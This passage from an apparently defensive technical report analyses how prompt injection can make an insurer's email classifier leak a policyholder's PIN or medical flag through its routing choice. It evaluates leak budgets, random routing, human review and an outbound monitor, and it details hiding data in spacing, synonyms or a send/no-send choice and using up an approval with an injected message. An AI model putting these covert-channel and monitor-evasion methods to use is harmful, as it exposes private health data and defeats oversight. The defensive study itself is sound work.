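- **Emails per sender.** The relative writes from two addresses and gets six emails, enough to identify the PIN.
- **Emails per day.** The relative sends three more tomorrow.
- **Emails per policy, for good.** This holds however many addresses or accounts the attacker has, unless the same secret is in several files. If a husband's file mentions his wife's treatment, each policy number gives the attacker another three emails.

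The software should therefore keep one count for each secret, or at least for each household, and reset it only if the secret changes. A medical history can't be changed the way a PIN can, so its count should never be reset.

An attacker can also use up the budget to lock out the real policyholder. When the budget runs out, the software should still accept emails but stop giving the classifier the file. A nurse service might send later emails straight to a nurse.

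*Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies a budget of this kind to longer answers. A small model on the user's computer reads a private document and works with a larger cloud model that sees only the question. For each word or part of a word in the answer, the system measures how far the document shifted the choice from what it would have been without the document, and subtracts that amount from the budget. Once the budget runs out, the document has no further influence.

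The budget is in nats, which are about 1.44 bits each. A random six-digit code has 13.8 nats, and a budget of 4 still allows up to a 34% chance of guessing it. A router limited to 55 outcomes, about as many as 4 nats can distinguish, would allow at most 55 chances in a million. The ledger's guarantee is weaker because it limits only the average leak, so answers could usually reveal nothing and occasionally reveal the whole code without exceeding the budget. In the tests, budgets of 4 and 16 nats kept a planted code out of every answer, but a developer who can count the outcomes gets a stronger guarantee.

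Budgets also work better for routers than for prose. On maths problems whose numbers were hidden from the cloud model, revealing the private numbers used 52 to 72 nats per answer, and with budgets of 16 nats or less, accuracy stayed close to that of the cloud model working without those numbers. One choice among five queues uses at most 1.6 nats. Yuan and colleagues add budgets up across answers, so ten answers about one document at 4 nats each can reveal up to 40 nats.

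### Sending some emails to a default queue

The insurer can also make the route less reliable on purpose, by ignoring the classifier for a random share of emails and sending them to a default queue. Before each email, the software draws a random number to decide this. The draw has to happen in code, where an injection can't influence it.

The table assumes that the default is one of the five queues and that a fifth of genuine emails belong there. The leak shown is the most an attacker could achieve by choosing the best questions.

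| Emails sent to the default | Genuine emails misrouted | Maximum leak per email | Emails needed for the PIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2.32 bits | at least 6 |
| 10% | 8% | 1.92 bits | at least 7 |
| 20% | 16% | 1.65 bits | at least 9 |
| 50% | 40% | 1.00 bit | at least 14 |
| 90% | 72% | 0.21 bits | at least 64 |

This is a poor trade-off. As Kaneko and Baldwin found in their experiments, the number of queries an attacker needs rises only in inverse proportion to the leak, so the insurer has to misroute most of its emails before the attack becomes slow. Showing two kinds of reply instead of five gives the same one-bit limit as the 50% row without misrouting any emails.

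Random routing does even less for the medical flag. The relative can assign "yes" and "no" to two queues other than the default, so any email the software doesn't divert reveals the answer with certainty. If the software diverts half of all emails, one attempt works half the time, and at least one of three attempts works 87.5% of the time. Random routing is useful for the flag only alongside a very tight budget. With one email per policy and half diverted, half of the policyholders' flags stay hidden.

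If a triage service does this, the default should be the most cautious queue, so that a misrouted email wastes a nurse's time rather than delaying someone's treatment.

### Monitoring what leaves

Metere's monitor is designed for an agent that an attacker has already taken over. Every outgoing text passes through ten stages, which remove invisible characters, replace lookalike letters with ordinary ones, replace synonyms with a standard word, estimate how much hidden data a message could hold, and control the timing. Each destination has a leak budget that refills over time. When the budget runs out, the monitor delays or blocks suspicious messages.

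Metere, who works for the company that makes the monitor, built tools that hid random data in messages and tried to recover it afterwards, with 20 trials for each method. With every stage of the monitor active, the tools recovered none of the data. In the default setting, where most stages only report what they find, the monitor removed an average of 60.2% of the hidden capacity. It flagged all the data hidden in spacing, punctuation, synonyms or encoded blocks, but let it through in full. An insurer using such a tool would need to change the default setting to block these leaks.

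Turning on every stage has drawbacks. Sending on a fixed schedule delays messages, and the scanner can mistake a legitimate attachment for hidden data. In an optional stage, a language model rewrites each message, but that model also reads the attacker's text, and the tests did not include this stage.

The monitor checks the text of messages, but not interactive elements or metadata. More importantly for a router, none of the methods tested hid data in a choice between two ordinary messages. "Our billing team will reply" contains no odd characters or unusual wording, and rewriting it without changing its meaning does not remove the leak. Metere writes that an agent can always leak one bit by sending a message or not sending it, and one bit is enough to reveal the medical flag. The budget for each destination has the same weakness as a cap for each sender, since the relative can use several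 addresses.

A monitor designed for the router would look for patterns across emails that are worth a person's attention, such as several emails about one policy landing in different queues within a week, or similar wording in emails about many policies. An attacker who needs only one email about one person would produce neither pattern.

### Human review

Triage by a nurse is safest, because a nurse can read the email and the file together without obeying an injection. At two minutes per email, 1,000 emails a day would take 33 hours of work. The insurer may prefer to have staff approve the classifier's choices, but this protects much less because an injected choice is hard to spot. To keep people from approving requests unread, Tallam and Miller would allow harmless reads without approval, ask for a quick confirmation before minor changes, and require stronger checks for anything irreversible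 or visible to outsiders.

Staff also need to know exactly what they are approving. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply, but the system records only that the agent may send one message. An injected message carrying private data goes out first and uses up the approval, so the system blocks the real reply. Tying the approval to the exact text fixes this, unless an observer can time the messages. If the private data matches the approved text, the injected message goes out a step early, and the observer learns of the match.

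The insurer could save its reviewers' time by classifying each email twice, once with the customer's file and once with a blank one, and passing it to a nurse only if the labels differ. A nurse should probably read these emails anyway, because the file affects their labels. They would also include many attacks. If an injection makes the route depend on the medical flag, "yes" and "no" customers get different labels, so at least one of those labels must differ from the blank-file label, provided the classifier gives consistent answers. A nurse who opens one of those emails may notice the injection.

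For the other group the labels match, and the email goes through without a nurse reading it. The relative could therefore still learn the flag from whether a nurse got involved, unless the two paths look the same from outside. The insurer would also have to measure on old emails how often the labels differ, because if they differ often, nearly every email would go to the nurses.
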